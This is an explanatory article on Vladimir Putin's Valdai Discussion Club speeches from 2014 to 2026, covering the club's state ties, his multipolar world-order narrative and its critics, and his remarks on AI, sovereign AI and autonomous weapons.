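# Putin's Valdai Discussion Club speeches on technology, AI and world order

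## What is the Valdai Discussion Club, and how should Putin's speeches there be read?

The Valdai Discussion Club is a foreign-policy think tank in Moscow. Each year, usually in autumn, it brings Russian officials and scholars together with foreign experts for several days of talks. The club is named after a lake near Veliky Novgorod, the city where it first met in 2004. Vladimir Putin has attended the annual meeting regularly since that first year. The meeting now closes with a plenary session, at which Putin gives a prepared speech and then takes questions, sometimes for hours.

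The speeches are mostly about how power is distributed in the world and Russia's quarrel with the West, meaning the United States and its allies, which Putin tends to treat as one political bloc. Technology gets less attention. In 2026 Putin listed artificial intelligence, along with climate, medicine and warfare, among the changes that he said had brought the world to a turning point. *Свет на прекретници* (2026), published by Sputnik Србија, the Serbian service of a Russian state outlet, contains a translation of the passage.

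### Who runs the club and who comes

The state news agency RIA Novosti, the magazine Russia Profile and the Council on Foreign and Defense Policy set up the club, according to *The Valdai International Discussion Club*, a page by Carleton University, a Canadian partner. The Council is a non-governmental association but has had close ties to the state from the start. According to karaganov.ru's *Council on Foreign and Defense Policy*, its founders in 1992 included politicians, businessmen, people from the arms industry and representatives of the "power ministries", the Russian term for the military and security services.

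In 2014, a foundation set up in 2011 took over all the club's projects. RIAC (2014) named the four bodies behind the foundation: the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC itself), the Council on Foreign and Defense Policy, the Higher School of Economics, and the Moscow State Institute of International Relations (MGIMO), the foreign ministry's university. That November the club's editor told an American newsletter that Valdai was "absolutely independent" and no longer had any connection with the news agency RIA Novosti (Ilyichev (2014), in *RIA Novosti is dead. Valdai Discussion Club?*). The club may well have cut its ties to the agency, but its independence from the Russian state is doubtful, since two of the four bodies are state universities. Ukraine and Canada have since sanctioned the foundation over the war in Ukraine.

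Fyodor Lukyanov, the club's most visible figure, moderates the plenary and puts the first questions to Putin. The World Economic Forum's short biography, *Fyodor Lukyanov*, lists him as research director of the Valdai foundation since 2015, which makes him a senior employee of the host. It also lists him as editor of the journal Russia in Global Affairs since 2002 and chairman of the Council's presidium from 2012.

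In its first decade the club was mainly a place for foreign specialists on Russia to meet the people who governed the country. The 2014 meeting widened the subject to global politics, and the guest list broadened too. *Vladimir Putin Meets with Members of the Valdai International Discussion Club*, the club's transcript of that year's plenary, reports 108 experts from 25 countries, 62 of them foreign. The Kremlin's *Valdai International Discussion Club meeting* reports 111 people from Russia and 40 other countries in 2022, at the first meeting after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia in Global Affairs' *Fyodor Lukyanov Moderated the Plenary Session of the 22nd Annual Meeting* reports 140 people from 42 countries in 2025.

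The number of countries represented grew by about two thirds between 2014 and 2022, while the number of participants hardly changed. Of the 19 countries that the journal names for 2025, three are Western (Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States), and most of the others are in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. But the organisers choose which countries to name, and neither the 2022 nor the 2025 figure comes with a count of foreign participants, so the size of any Western withdrawal is hard to judge.

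The guests of honour had begun to change before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which changed them further. In 2014 Putin responded on stage to a former French prime minister, Dominique de Villepin, and a former Austrian chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel. In 2019 the leaders of Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan, Jordan and the Philippines attended the plenary.

### How the plenary works

Every meeting has a theme, and the club's experts usually publish a report on it. Rossiiskaya gazeta (2025), the Russian government's newspaper, describes the report as the starting point for four days of discussion that culminate in the presidential session. The 2025 report was titled "Dr. Chaos or: How to Stop Worrying and Love the Disorder".

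On the last day, Lukyanov opens the session, says a few words about the preceding debates and calls Putin to the stage. Putin gives his speech, Lukyanov interviews him, and then the guests ask questions. Das Blättchen (2025), a German periodical, describes the same three parts. The speech is the short part; in 2025 it took about 30 minutes and the questions about three hours, according to RT's *Putin in Q&A at influential Valdai policy forum*, a live page from the Russian state broadcaster.

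Lukyanov often calls on questioners by name. In the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Valdai International Discussion Club* (2018), Lukyanov welcomes Andrei Sushentsov of MGIMO, who asks about American biological laboratories in other countries, a standing complaint of the Russian government. Sushentsov had ties to the club, and three years later he co-wrote one of its reports with Lukyanov.

These are the sessions that matter most for Putin's views on technology and world order:

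| Plenary | Place | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2014 | Sochi | The World Order: New Rules or a Game without Rules |
| 19 October 2017 | Sochi | Creative Destruction: Will a New World Order Emerge from the Current Conflicts? |
| 21 October 2021 | Sochi | Global Shake-Up in the 21st Century: The Individual, Values and the State |
| 27 October 2022 | Moscow | A Post-Hegemonic World: Justice and Security for Everyone |
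| 5 October 2023 | Sochi | Fair Multipolarity: How to Ensure Security and Development for Everyone |
| 7 November 2024 | Sochi | Lasting Peace on What Basis? (with a subtitle about shared security and equal chances to develop) |
| 2 October 2025 | Sochi | The Polycentric World: Instructions for Use |
| 1 October 2026 | Moscow region | Responsibility for the Future: Limits of the Possible, or Limitless Possibilities? |

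None of the themes mentions AI. Putin did not mention it in his 2014 speech either, referring only in passing to changes in "industry, information and social technologies". He did mention it in his prepared speeches of 2017, 2021 and 2026. A topic's place on the conference programme is weaker evidence of Putin's interest than a mention in his speech, because participants may discuss it without him. In 2025 they discussed AI and scientific and technological sovereignty in the days before he arrived.

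### Three terms

*Multipolarity* means a world order with several centres of power and no single dominant state. The more often a country that Washington has barred from American banks can still borrow in Beijing and sell its oil to India, the more multipolar the world is. "Polycentric", the word in the 2025 theme, means much the same, and Putin was already using it at Valdai in 2014.

*Technological sovereignty* is a state's ability to develop and run key technologies without depending on foreign suppliers who could withdraw or control them. For example, when Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022, cards issued by Russian banks stopped working abroad but kept working inside Russia, because a domestic system processed the payments there.

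*Sovereign AI* applies the same idea to AI, meaning that the state controls the models, data and computing. For example, a tax office might run a domestically trained model on servers at home. Sending its files to an American company's model instead would not be sovereign AI, because the company or the US government could end the service. Many arrangements fall in between, such as a domestic model that runs on imported chips.

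### What a speech is worth, and what an answer is worth

A line in the prepared text is better evidence of policy than a remark in the discussion, because officials have settled on it beforehand. The day before the 2025 plenary, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov even told reporters that Putin would stress the idea of a polycentric world order (TASS's *Putin’s speech at Valdai Discussion Club on Thursday* (2025)). An answer in the discussion depends on who asked the question, how they asked it, and Putin's mood three hours into the event.

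Russian journalists read the speeches for what is new in them. *Оружие большой валдайности* (Колесников, 2026) is a report by Andrei Kolesnikov, a special correspondent of the newspaper Kommersant. Its summary calls the 2026 text an *ustanovochnaya* speech, one that sets the line for others to follow, and promises to record the slightest novelties in it, chiefly by comparing it with the previous speech. This method is sensible because Putin repeats much of what he has told Valdai before, so a new phrase in the prepared text deserves more attention than a familiar one, however forceful.

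Putin's answers at Valdai can be milder than his speeches, as in 2014. In that year's speech he accused the United States of a "unilateral diktat" and of trying to reshape the world to suit itself. Toby Gati, an adviser at an American law firm, then objected that Putin had in effect named the United States as the world's single great problem. Putin replied that he did not see the United States as a threat to Russia, and that only the policies of its "ruling establishment" were misguided. Someone who read only this answer would think his position milder than the speech suggests.

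Putin's answers to questions, however, sometimes contain facts that a speechwriter would have left out. Asked that day to reconstruct the events in Crimea, he said that Russia had used its armed forces to block Ukrainian units there, which makes his answer a better source than the speech for what Russia had done.

Putin's speeches and answers at Valdai have no legal force. A policy becomes law in Russia when parliament passes a bill and the president signs it, or when the president issues a decree, as he did for the national AI strategy in October 2019. His Valdai statements are not reliable promises either. In 2014, he told the audience that Russia respected Ukraine's sovereignty and would continue to do so. Russia had annexed Crimea seven months earlier, and it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

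### Transcripts and translations

The Kremlin publishes transcripts of the plenaries in Russian and English on its website, and the English page for 2018 also has a full video with English translation. Other sites copy the text, sometimes incompletely. The club's own English version of the 2014 session is labelled "excerpts". The website American Rhetoric has a copy of the 2014 speech alone, Putin's *Remarks at the Final Plenary Meeting* (2014), which it credits to the Kremlin's translators.

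Foreigners' questions are the least reliable part of these texts. In the 2014 transcript, the words of Gati and Neil Buckley of the Financial Times carry the note "retranslated from Russian", meaning they had been translated into Russian and then back. In this version, Gati asks Putin about the "genetic code" of the United States in the post-war world, in quotation marks, as if repeating him. The phrase does not appear in the speech as the club printed it. It may be an accident of the double translation, or it may refer to something the excerpts leave out.

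Even the meeting titles vary between sources and translations. The table takes the 2024 theme from the Kremlin's *Valdai Discussion Club meeting* (2024), but Russia in Global Affairs, Lukyanov's journal, calls the same meeting "Security for Each and Everyone. Together Into a New World". The German version of the 2025 theme refers to an instruction for *adapting* to the polycentric world, while the English version has "Instructions for Use". An argument that rests on a single English word therefore needs to be checked against the Russian original.

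News agency headlines are also difficult to interpret because they often leave out whether Putin was reading his speech or answering a question. On 1 October 2026, РИА Новости's *Миру нужно своевременно выработать правила использования ИИ, заявил Путин* (2026) reported Putin as saying that the world needed to work out rules for the use of AI in good time. It was published at 20:44, about two and a half hours after he started speaking at about 18:13, according to Коммерсантъ's *Путин начал выступление на пленарной сессии клуба «Валдай»* (2026). The gap suggests that he was answering a question. But a digest of the opening speech in the magazine Profil (Церковный, *Реформа ООН, искусственный интеллект, украинский конфликт*) also has AI in its headline, so the agency may have been reporting the speech late, and only the transcript can settle which it was.

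### A real exchange or a stage?

People who have attended Valdai disagree about what kind of event it is. At the 2014 session, Putin spoke of a "Valdai spirit", a free and open atmosphere in which people could voice very different opinions. Accounts of the previous year's meeting give this some independent support. One from Brookings (2013), a Washington research institute, calls the forum Kremlin-sponsored but reports discordant voices, including several vocal critics of how Putin ran Russia. Carnegie Endowment (2013) found no servile questions at that meeting and doubted another observer's verdict that Putin's speech had been a "triumphant benefit performance".

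Others have seen the club as propaganda for about as long as it has existed. Nikolay Petrov, then at the Carnegie Moscow Center, called it a propaganda project of the Kremlin, and the sociologist Lilia Shevtsova wrote about its foreign guests under the title "Putin's Useful Idiots". The institutional evidence supports them. A state news agency was among the founders, the moderator comes from the host organisation, and a spokesman announces the message in advance. Brookings noticed critics in the room at the 2013 meeting, but still summed it up as two strong messages from the Kremlin, that Russia was back as a world power and that it offered an alternative to Western values. *European ‘hysteria,’ Trump’s ‘paper tigers’ comment, and MAGA values* (2025), from the independent Russian outlet Meduza, likewise treated the 2025 session as a set of messages for the West.

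Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, argued in 2016 that the main benefit to foreign guests was learning the official line, and that the drawback was lending the Russian government some legitimacy.

Either side can cite Buckley's question in 2014. He asked Putin, in front of the other guests, whether Ukraine was a real country and why reporters, including the Financial Times's own, were seeing soldiers in Russian uniform in its southeast. Nobody stopped him, and the club printed the question. Putin answered the first part at length, with a history of Ukraine's borders since 1922, but never addressed the soldiers. This suggests that critics could speak at Valdai, at least in those years, but could not make Putin answer. The examples of open dissent date from 2013 and 2014, when Western specialists were still the club's core audience. For the later sessions, it is safer to read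 the prepared speech as a message to foreign audiences and the discussion as a place where Putin may occasionally say more than that message required.

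## What world order has Putin described at Valdai, and what part does rivalry with the West play?

Since 2014 Putin has told roughly the same story at Valdai. In his account, the United States and its allies came out of the Cold War with unchecked power and misused it. Other countries grew stronger and stopped taking orders, and the world now has several centres of power that must work out new rules together. His view of how far this shift has gone has changed over time. In 2014 he warned that the old rules were breaking down, in 2025 he described the new order as already in place, and in 2026 his main worry was surviving the transition.

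Russia's argument for a multipolar world is older than Putin's Valdai speeches. Russia and China signed a joint declaration in favour of one in 1997, and at the Munich Security Conference in 2007 Putin attacked the idea of a world with a single master.

### 2014: a complaint about rules

In 2014, Putin said that the Cold War had ended without a peace treaty or any agreement on new rules, and that the self-declared winners took this as permission to rearrange the world. He compared them to people who suddenly come into a fortune and use it foolishly. His examples included Iraq, Libya and Syria.

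His other main example was the sanctions that the United States and the European Union had imposed on Russia that year over Crimea and the fighting in eastern Ukraine. Putin argued that they harmed more than Russia, because they undermined World Trade Organization rules and the safety of private property, and would push other countries to depend less on the dollar. But Russia had also restricted trade during political disputes. Two months earlier it had banned most food imports from the countries that had sanctioned it, and in 2006 it had stopped buying Georgian wine, officially on health grounds, during a quarrel with Georgia's government.

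Putin said that more centres of power would, by themselves, probably make the world less stable, which was why states needed to agree on rules. Less than two weeks after the session, its moderator, Lukyanov (2014), observed in *Playing by the rules and without rules* that Putin's tone towards the United States had been growing more confrontational for several years.

### 2022 and 2023: from complaint to programme

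By the 2022 plenary, Russia had been fighting its full-scale war in Ukraine for eight months, and four weeks earlier it had declared four more Ukrainian regions part of Russia. According to the Kremlin's transcript, Lukyanov opened the session by telling Putin that participants had been debating who runs the world and whether anyone can run it.

Putin said the West could no longer rule the world as it had. He borrowed Lenin's description of a revolutionary situation, in which the rulers cannot go on in the old way and the ruled refuse to, and predicted the most dangerous decade since the Second World War. He added that Russia did not want to become the new hegemon. He also distinguished between a West of traditional, mainly Christian values, which he said had much in common with Russia, and an aggressive, neocolonial West. This distinction allowed him to attack Western governments while still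 appealing to their conservative voters.

Western sanctions had also grown, and now included a freeze on about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. This gave Putin a much better example for his old warning about the dollar. Later events have only partly supported that warning. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold each year from 2022 to 2024, far more than in earlier years, but the dollar still made up about 58% of the world's disclosed currency reserves at the end of 2024.

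In October 2023 Putin moved from what was wrong with the old order to what should replace it. The philosopher Kanterian, in *A Multipolar World?*, summarises the speech as a plan for a world of "civilization-states", large communities with an age-old identity, such as Russia, China and India. Putin contrasted them with a globalisation that he called soulless and accused the West of imposing by force. He then set out six principles for relations between states:

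1. Openness. States should not put artificial barriers in the way of trade or of contact between people. Sanctions are the obvious target.
2. Diversity. No country may tell another how to live, which covers social values as well as political systems.
3. Representation. Nobody has the right to run the world on behalf of others, and the states that a problem directly affects should settle it among themselves.
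4. Security for all. No state or alliance should make itself safer at the expense of others. Putin has mainly NATO's expansion in mind.
5. Justice. Every country should have access to the benefits of the modern world, and an attempt to deny them to a country counts as aggression.
6. Equality. Rich and powerful states may not give orders to the rest.

Much of this is close to the United Nations Charter, and few governments would object to it in public. The fifth principle is unusual because it could make an export ban an act of aggression, whereas the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition covers only the use of armed force. States usually claim a right to defend themselves against aggression. The list protects countries and peoples but not individuals whose own governments mistreat them. Kanterian's subtitle describes the dispute over multipolarity as a conflict between the individual and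 the collective.

### 2024 and 2025: the new order arrives

Putin restated the six principles in November 2024. In Sputnik International's *Full Video* (2024), he reworded the first, calling openness the most important value for most countries and warning that cutting ties was especially dangerous during natural disasters and social upheavals. The sixth had become "sovereign equality", the UN Charter's term for the rule that all states have the same legal standing.

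In his 2024 address, Putin described the emerging order as unlike the Westphalian or Yalta systems, according to Republic.ru (2024), a Russian outlet that published highlights of the speech. Historians have traditionally credited the 1648 treaties of Westphalia with founding a Europe of sovereign states. At Yalta in 1945, Stalin, Roosevelt and Churchill settled much of the postwar order. In both cases, the winners or survivors of a great war drew up the terms. Putin predicted that the new order would emerge without such a settlement, as "new powers" rose and nations became more conscious of their own interests.

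A year later he treated the prediction as fulfilled. The American Conservative, a US magazine, quotes him saying that multipolarity "is already shaping the framework, within which the governments act". He called this framework more open and democratic than the old one, and said that in it "practically nothing is predetermined". He also gave his clearest explanation of why multipolarity arose, calling it the international system's reaction to the West's attempt to put everyone into one hierarchy with itself at the top.

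Putin also used the example of the 25% tariff that the United States added on Indian goods in August 2025 because India bought Russian oil. He argued that India had no economic reason to stop buying it, since he estimated that India would lose 9 to 10 billion dollars by giving up Russian energy, about as much as the tariff would cost it.

Putin was still harsh towards the West. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Bullish Putin lays out vision for multipolar world* (2025) reports that he described nearly all NATO members as now fighting against Russia and called France's seizure of a tanker "piracy". But his tone was confident, and he presented Russia as holding out with time on its side.

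### 2026: getting there alive

The turning point that Putin announced on 1 October 2026 was partly political. He said, in Sputnik Србија's translation, that East and West, North and South would sooner or later have to agree on the principles of a new order. The more urgent task, he said, was to keep the peace while states had thrown out many legal norms and had yet to create new ones. Sputnik International's *Russia Charts Its Own Course Into Future* (2026) paraphrases him as arguing that a multipolar world is inevitable, but that countries can so far only sketch it and need to survive the present instability. RIA Novosti reported that he called reducing the risks along the way the main task.

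According to Rossiiskaya gazeta's summary, Putin said the West's real influence is falling, and he still expected the world to become better as Western hegemony ends. He also warned that governments may export instability to keep their own countries stable. Xinhua's *Putin warns against seeking Russia's "strategic defeat"* (2026) adds that he wanted states to respect the spirit of the law, established customs and moral restraints, as well as the law's written text. He said Russia was ready to help draw up a roadmap to a more stable order.

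The world order Putin described included a reformed United Nations. He said that the organisation worked far less democratically than its founders had intended and that Asia, Africa and Latin America should have a larger role in it, but that fair reform required a consensus that was hard to reach at present. He had said much the same in 2017. PONARS Eurasia's *Putin hosts another Valdai to draw attention away from Russia's stagnation*, a sceptical account of that year's session, lists UN reform by broad consensus among the clichés he recycled. Russia gives up nothing by insisting on consensus, because any amendment to the Charter already needs the approval of all five permanent members of the Security Council, including Russia. Russia used its veto in the Council the day after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine began, to block a resolution condemning the invasion.

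The nuclear warning got most of the headlines abroad. That week Russia had told NATO that it was ready to use nuclear weapons if the alliance tried to cut off Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. When Lukyanov brought up the tension in the Baltic, Putin replied that a direct attack on Kaliningrad would "inevitably and immediately" raise the question of using all of Russia's weapons. He did not specify nuclear weapons (ABC News, *Putin warns of using 'all weapons' in its arsenal*, 2026), but he endorsed the earlier nuclear warning. NATO denied that it was targeting Kaliningrad. Putin also said that Russia had no plans to attack anyone.

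Putin had already described a declining West and a multipolar future in earlier speeches. The sense of danger was a change from 2025, but he had also warned of instability in 2014 and of a dangerous decade in 2022, so the optimism of 2025 now looks like the exception. Three other things stand out more.

Valdai's 2025 theme had been the "polycentric" world, but Putin now said that the world was moving towards an order more "polyphonic" than polycentric, in which every voice can be heard. According to the Russian text published by Xinhua's Russian service, he added that those used to singing solo would have to learn the new score. The new term promises small countries more, at least in words, because a world with several centres can still ignore everyone outside them.

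He also raised the question of rules for armed conflict, arguing that wars would keep happening. He said the way out of the war in Ukraine was mutual compromise and a restored balance of forces, with neither side defeated. That position may reflect pressure on Russia as much as principle. At the same session, he conceded that Ukrainian strikes on oil refineries had cost Russia 1% of its GDP, according to The Straits Times' *World living through a dangerous moment, says Putin* (2026), though he refused to stop Russian strikes around the Black Sea.

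The state broadcaster's site Vesti quotes Putin as saying, probably in the discussion, that the modern world cannot have two, three or four poles because it is too complex to divide into blocs. That is in tension with his remark that he was ready for a three-way meeting with Xi Jinping and Donald Trump if the sides prepared a proper agenda. Great powers can meet without dividing up the world, but smaller countries would still be right to ask who would represent them.

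### The Ukraine objection

Russia's treatment of Ukraine is the hardest test of the six principles. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, and Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia broke that promise when it annexed Crimea and again when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

At Valdai in 2014, Putin defended the annexation of Crimea by citing the right to self-determination in the UN Charter and the precedent of Kosovo, whose independence most Western states had recognised without Serbia's consent. The precedent is embarrassing for those states, but the cases differ. Kosovo declared independence after almost nine years under UN administration, and no neighbour annexed it. Crimea held its referendum less than three weeks after Russian soldiers seized its parliament, and Russia signed the annexation treaty two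 days after the vote.

Putin justifies the invasion of Ukraine as self-defence. In 2026 he told the Valdai audience that Russia had neither wanted nor started the war. He says the West spent years encouraging hatred of Russia in Ukraine, pushed radicals into a coup in Kyiv in 2014 and left Russia no choice but to take up arms. NATO's reply to the Kaliningrad message that week called the war an "unprovoked war of aggression". Critics can also point out that Ukraine had not attacked Russia, and that in 2022 it was not a NATO member and had no date for joining. Fighting in the Donbas, the eastern region Putin said he was protecting, killed about 2,000 civilians in 2014, but UN monitors counted 25 civilian deaths there in 2021.

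Most governments, including many outside the West, sided with the critics. In March 2022, 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly to deplore the invasion, and only Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea and Syria voted with Russia. China, India and South Africa were among the 35 that abstained. The consensus has since weakened. A resolution in support of Ukraine in February 2025 won 93 votes, and the United States voted against it.

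Putin has serious defenders on what caused the Ukraine crisis. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault* (2014) that NATO's and the EU's push eastward threatened a core Russian interest and that any great power would have reacted. Even if he is right, his argument does not defend the principles, because it rests on the idea that great powers will not let their neighbours choose their alliances freely, which is the opposite of sovereign equality.

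Putin invokes the principle of security for all selectively. He accuses NATO of breaking a promise in the European charter that Russia signed in Istanbul in 1999, under which states agreed not to strengthen their security at the expense of others. The same paragraph of the charter affirms each state's right to choose its alliances and denies every state a sphere of influence. NATO governments tend to rely on those provisions, but unlike Russia, they have not annexed territory to enforce their reading.

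### Description or claim?

Some scholars who do not share Putin's politics agree that power has spread. Amitav Acharya argued in *The End of American World Order* (2014) that the American-led order was ending whether or not the United States itself declined. He called its successor "multiplex" rather than "multipolar", partly because "multipolar" suggests a return to the rivalries of European great powers. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth dispute that the world is multipolar at all. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023) they argue that a multipolar system needs at least three states of roughly equal strength at the top, and that only the United States and China come close, so Russia would not count as a pole.

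Putin's explanation of why global power has shifted is weaker than his description of the shift. China, the most important rising power, grew rich largely by joining the World Trade Organization in 2001 and selling goods to Western consumers, not because the West misused its power. Western misuse of power can better explain what rising powers did with their new strength, such as holding more gold or continuing to buy Russian oil.

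Others see the talk of a multipolar world mainly as a claim to territory and influence. *Bloomberg*, a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN of a Bloomberg column on the 2014 meeting, likens Russia's plan to the Monroe Doctrine, the 1823 American policy that warned European powers off the Americas. On this reading, a "balance of interests" among great powers would replace universal values. But Putin told Valdai that year that Russia was not trying to rebuild an empire and needed no special place in the world.

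Ruth Deyermond, a specialist in Russian foreign policy at King's College London, argues in *The Uses of Sovereignty in Twenty-first Century Russian Foreign Policy* (2016) that Russia applies two standards, defending strict sovereignty in the world at large but treating the sovereignty of former Soviet states as conditional. Her account fits the speeches better than a charge of simple hypocrisy, because Putin rarely hides the second standard. At the 2026 session, according to Sputnik International, he said that Ukraine could not exist independently.

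## What has Putin said at Valdai about technology and AI?

Before 2024, Putin's remarks on AI in his Valdai speeches were mostly questions about how thinking machines would affect jobs and human nature, and he did not dwell on them. In the 2024 discussion he was more practical, saying that Russia was short of workers and needed its own AI. In 2026 AI was back in his prepared speech, where he warned of "digital totalitarianism", and the subject came up again afterwards.

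### 2017 to 2023: mostly questions

Seven weeks before his 2017 Valdai speech, Putin told Russian pupils that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. At Valdai he sounded more worried. He said automation and digitalisation were already changing economies, societies, cultures and values. He asked, without answering, what place people would have in a triangle of humans, machines and nature, how they would keep their jobs, and whether they would lose control of AI. He also said science and technology would count for more in a country's influence, alongside the older measures of territory, military power and natural resources.

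In the same speech, Putin gave an early version of the 2026 warning. He said that without freedom, justice and respect for traditional values, the "brave new world" of technology would become a world of totalitarianism and castes.

In his 2021 speech, Putin discussed AI alongside genetics and medicine. He asked, "What will happen if machines surpass humans in the ability to think?" He also asked how far doctors and scientists could alter the human body before a person became something else. He said that nobody could stop these changes and that they would reach every country, whatever its political system. Much of the speech defended a cautious conservatism. The questions supported that argument, because people who cannot tell how technology will change their lives have a reason to keep familiar institutions. But they give little indication of what Putin wanted Russia to do about AI.

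AI then largely disappeared from the prepared speeches until 2026. In the 2022 speech, Putin said that technology should narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and cited the nuclear power plants Russia builds abroad, where it also trains local staff. His six principles of 2023 included a right to share in the benefits of modern development, which would cover technology, but he did not single out AI. He made news that year by announcing, in an answer about nuclear doctrine, a successful test of the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

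### 2024: AI as the new atom

The questions on AI in the 2024 discussion also covered biased algorithms and the power of Western platforms. An algorithm is biased if it systematically favours some people or views over others. For example, a chatbot trained mainly on American text may present an American view of a war as neutral. Russia also had a recent grievance about platforms, because YouTube had blocked Russian state-funded media channels worldwide in March 2022. A company in California had therefore decided what tens of millions of Russian users could watch on the site.

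Putin's answer was mainly about what AI could do for Russia. He said that the country was short of workers, with unemployment at 2.4%, and that AI could help fill the gap. He compared AI with nuclear energy, said that AI could not be banned, and called for Russia to develop its own.

The unemployment figure matched Russia's official statistics, but the government had partly caused the labour shortage. It had called up about 300,000 men in the autumn of 2022, hundreds of thousands of other people had left the country, and arms factories were competing for those who remained. AI could take over some office work sooner than welding or lorry driving, jobs that Russian employers were also struggling to fill. In 2017 Putin had asked how people would keep their jobs, but by 2024 he was worried about a shortage of workers.

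AI most resembles nuclear technology in having both civil and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further to make material for a bomb. Similarly, software that recognises objects in pictures can check crops for disease or identify tanks. Governments are also reluctant to hold back in either field because they fear their rivals will not.

The nuclear comparison works much less well for control. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear plants, can check what happens to uranium because inspectors can measure how much there is. It treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could build a bomb. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy without removing the original, so finding one copy doesn't tell an inspector how many others exist. Developers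 also publish many capable models for anyone to download.

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. They are physical and expensive, and few companies can make them, so governments can restrict their sale, as the United States has done since 2022. But chips matter most for training large models and serving many users. Once trained, a small model can run on ordinary computers.

Nuclear history also gives only limited support to Putin's claim that AI cannot be banned. Governments never banned nuclear energy, but they restricted how states could use it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear-armed states and required the other members to open their civil plants to inspectors. Four more countries have built nuclear weapons since then, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s. The comparison therefore supports limiting particular uses of AI better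 than it supports giving up on limits. Russia has recently been loosening its own nuclear limits. At Valdai in 2023 Putin said Russia could withdraw its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests, which the United States had never ratified, and he signed the withdrawal into law the following month.

Russian-made AI would address part of the complaint about Western platforms, because no foreign company could switch it off. It would not remove bias, because the people who train and supervise a Russian model also choose which answers it can give about a war. A Russian user who distrusts those people is no better off than one who distrusts Google.

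### 2026: the speech

Putin seems to have said almost nothing about AI at Valdai in 2025, although the participants had discussed it that week. Drones were the technology that got attention. When Lukyanov asked about the drones people had seen over Denmark, Putin joked that he would not send any more.

A year later he returned to AI in the speech itself. According to KazanFirst (2026), a news site in Tatarstan, he called it the most obvious example of the new dilemmas that a changing world creates and said that everyone still had to learn to live and work with it. He asked how its rapid development would affect humanity's intellectual level and its "spiritual, cultural heritage". He may have meant that people who let machines think for them will get out of practice, or that models built in a few countries will crowd out smaller cultures. Both worries are reasonable, but his question was as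 general as those of 2017 and 2021.

Putin went further in a passage on digital totalitarianism. Rossiiskaya gazeta reports that he cited experts who increasingly worry that AI could be used to bring everyone "to a common denominator" and strip people of their individuality, through algorithms tuned to the interests of whoever was attempting this. Putin was careful to attribute this worry to the experts, but he said himself that such a society would be as dead-end, gloomy and inhumane as the totalitarian ones of the past. The newspaper's account identifies neither the experts nor the people behind the algorithms. Given the rest of his Valdai speeches, many listeners probably thought of American technology companies.

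Putin also said that AI was already making decisions itself in both civil and military use, based on "its own understanding of expediency". He added that nobody could stop technical progress, but that people had to understand its consequences, above all in warfare, because algorithms would take on more and more responsibility. Sputnik's Chinese service presented his remarks as a warning about the risks of military AI.

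Neither report names an incident. Rossiiskaya gazeta quotes Putin as speaking of a "case" in the singular, which may be a transcription error. The claim is hard to judge without an example, because a bank's fraud filter also makes a decision by its own criteria when it freezes a card, and few people would find that alarming. Putin could have cited military examples. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made drones in Libya could attack without a link to an operator. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that Russia was using the V2U, an attack drone that found and chose its targets with AI.

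The last main AI passage was another question, about how increasingly digital states could keep their sovereignty. Rossiiskaya gazeta quotes Putin as wanting them to guarantee their security and identity without isolating themselves from world progress or falling behind in technology. This is broader than the usual case for technological sovereignty, which concerns reliance on foreign suppliers and can be met with domestic ones. A government that also wants to protect its country's identity may want a say in what its citizens read and watch.

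### 2026: the answers

Two more remarks almost certainly came from the discussion, judging by when they were reported. Rossiiskaya gazeta had published its report on the speech's AI passages by 19:14, but RT did not report the first remark until 20:58, and Prime (2026), a Russian state agency for economic news, did not report the second until 21:13.

RT quotes Putin as saying "it would be very good" to work out timely rules for using AI "in the interests of all humanity", but its report contains no specific rule, deadline or negotiating forum. He was more definite about human control, saying, according to Prime, that AI can and should, "at least today", be a tool in human hands, and that the final decisions must rest with people.

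Putin's answer is hard to reconcile with his speech. If algorithms take on ever more responsibility, at some point the person who formally makes the final decision will merely approve an algorithm's output. A soldier with two seconds to confirm a target may already be in that position. Putin did not explain how much time, information or power to refuse a person would need for the decision to count as human.

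### Rules for weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have been working since 2014 on the question of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement once someone has switched them on. The talks take place under a 1980 UN convention on inhumane weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can hold up an agreement.

Russia has long opposed new binding rules there. It set out its reasons in a 2017 working paper, *Examination of Various Dimensions of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, and has repeated most of them since. It argues that the existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons and that states have not agreed on what counts as one. It also fears that a ban would hold back civil technology, which is hard to separate from military technology. In its view, automated weapons could be more accurate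 than soldiers, who get tired or frightened. Russia accepts that humans should keep control, but wants each state to decide how.

Some of this is persuasive. Weapons vary widely in how much they do on their own, from old naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles to drones that search for targets, and a badly drawn definition could cover too much or too little. The laws of war already require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but they don't specify how closely a person must supervise a machine that makes the distinction, which a treaty could settle.

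Russia also argued in the 2017 paper that the main problem with the debate was the lack of working examples of these weapons. Putin has since undercut that argument by telling Valdai that AI already makes its own decisions in military use. If he is right, it is arguably already too late to introduce rules "in time", as he wants.

Russia's UN votes are consistent with its papers. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A year later the United States also voted against a similar resolution, so Russia is not the only military power that prefers to avoid new restrictions. But in 2019 Russia joined a consensus on guiding principles that are not legally binding, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Putin's answer about final decisions is close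 to that principle.

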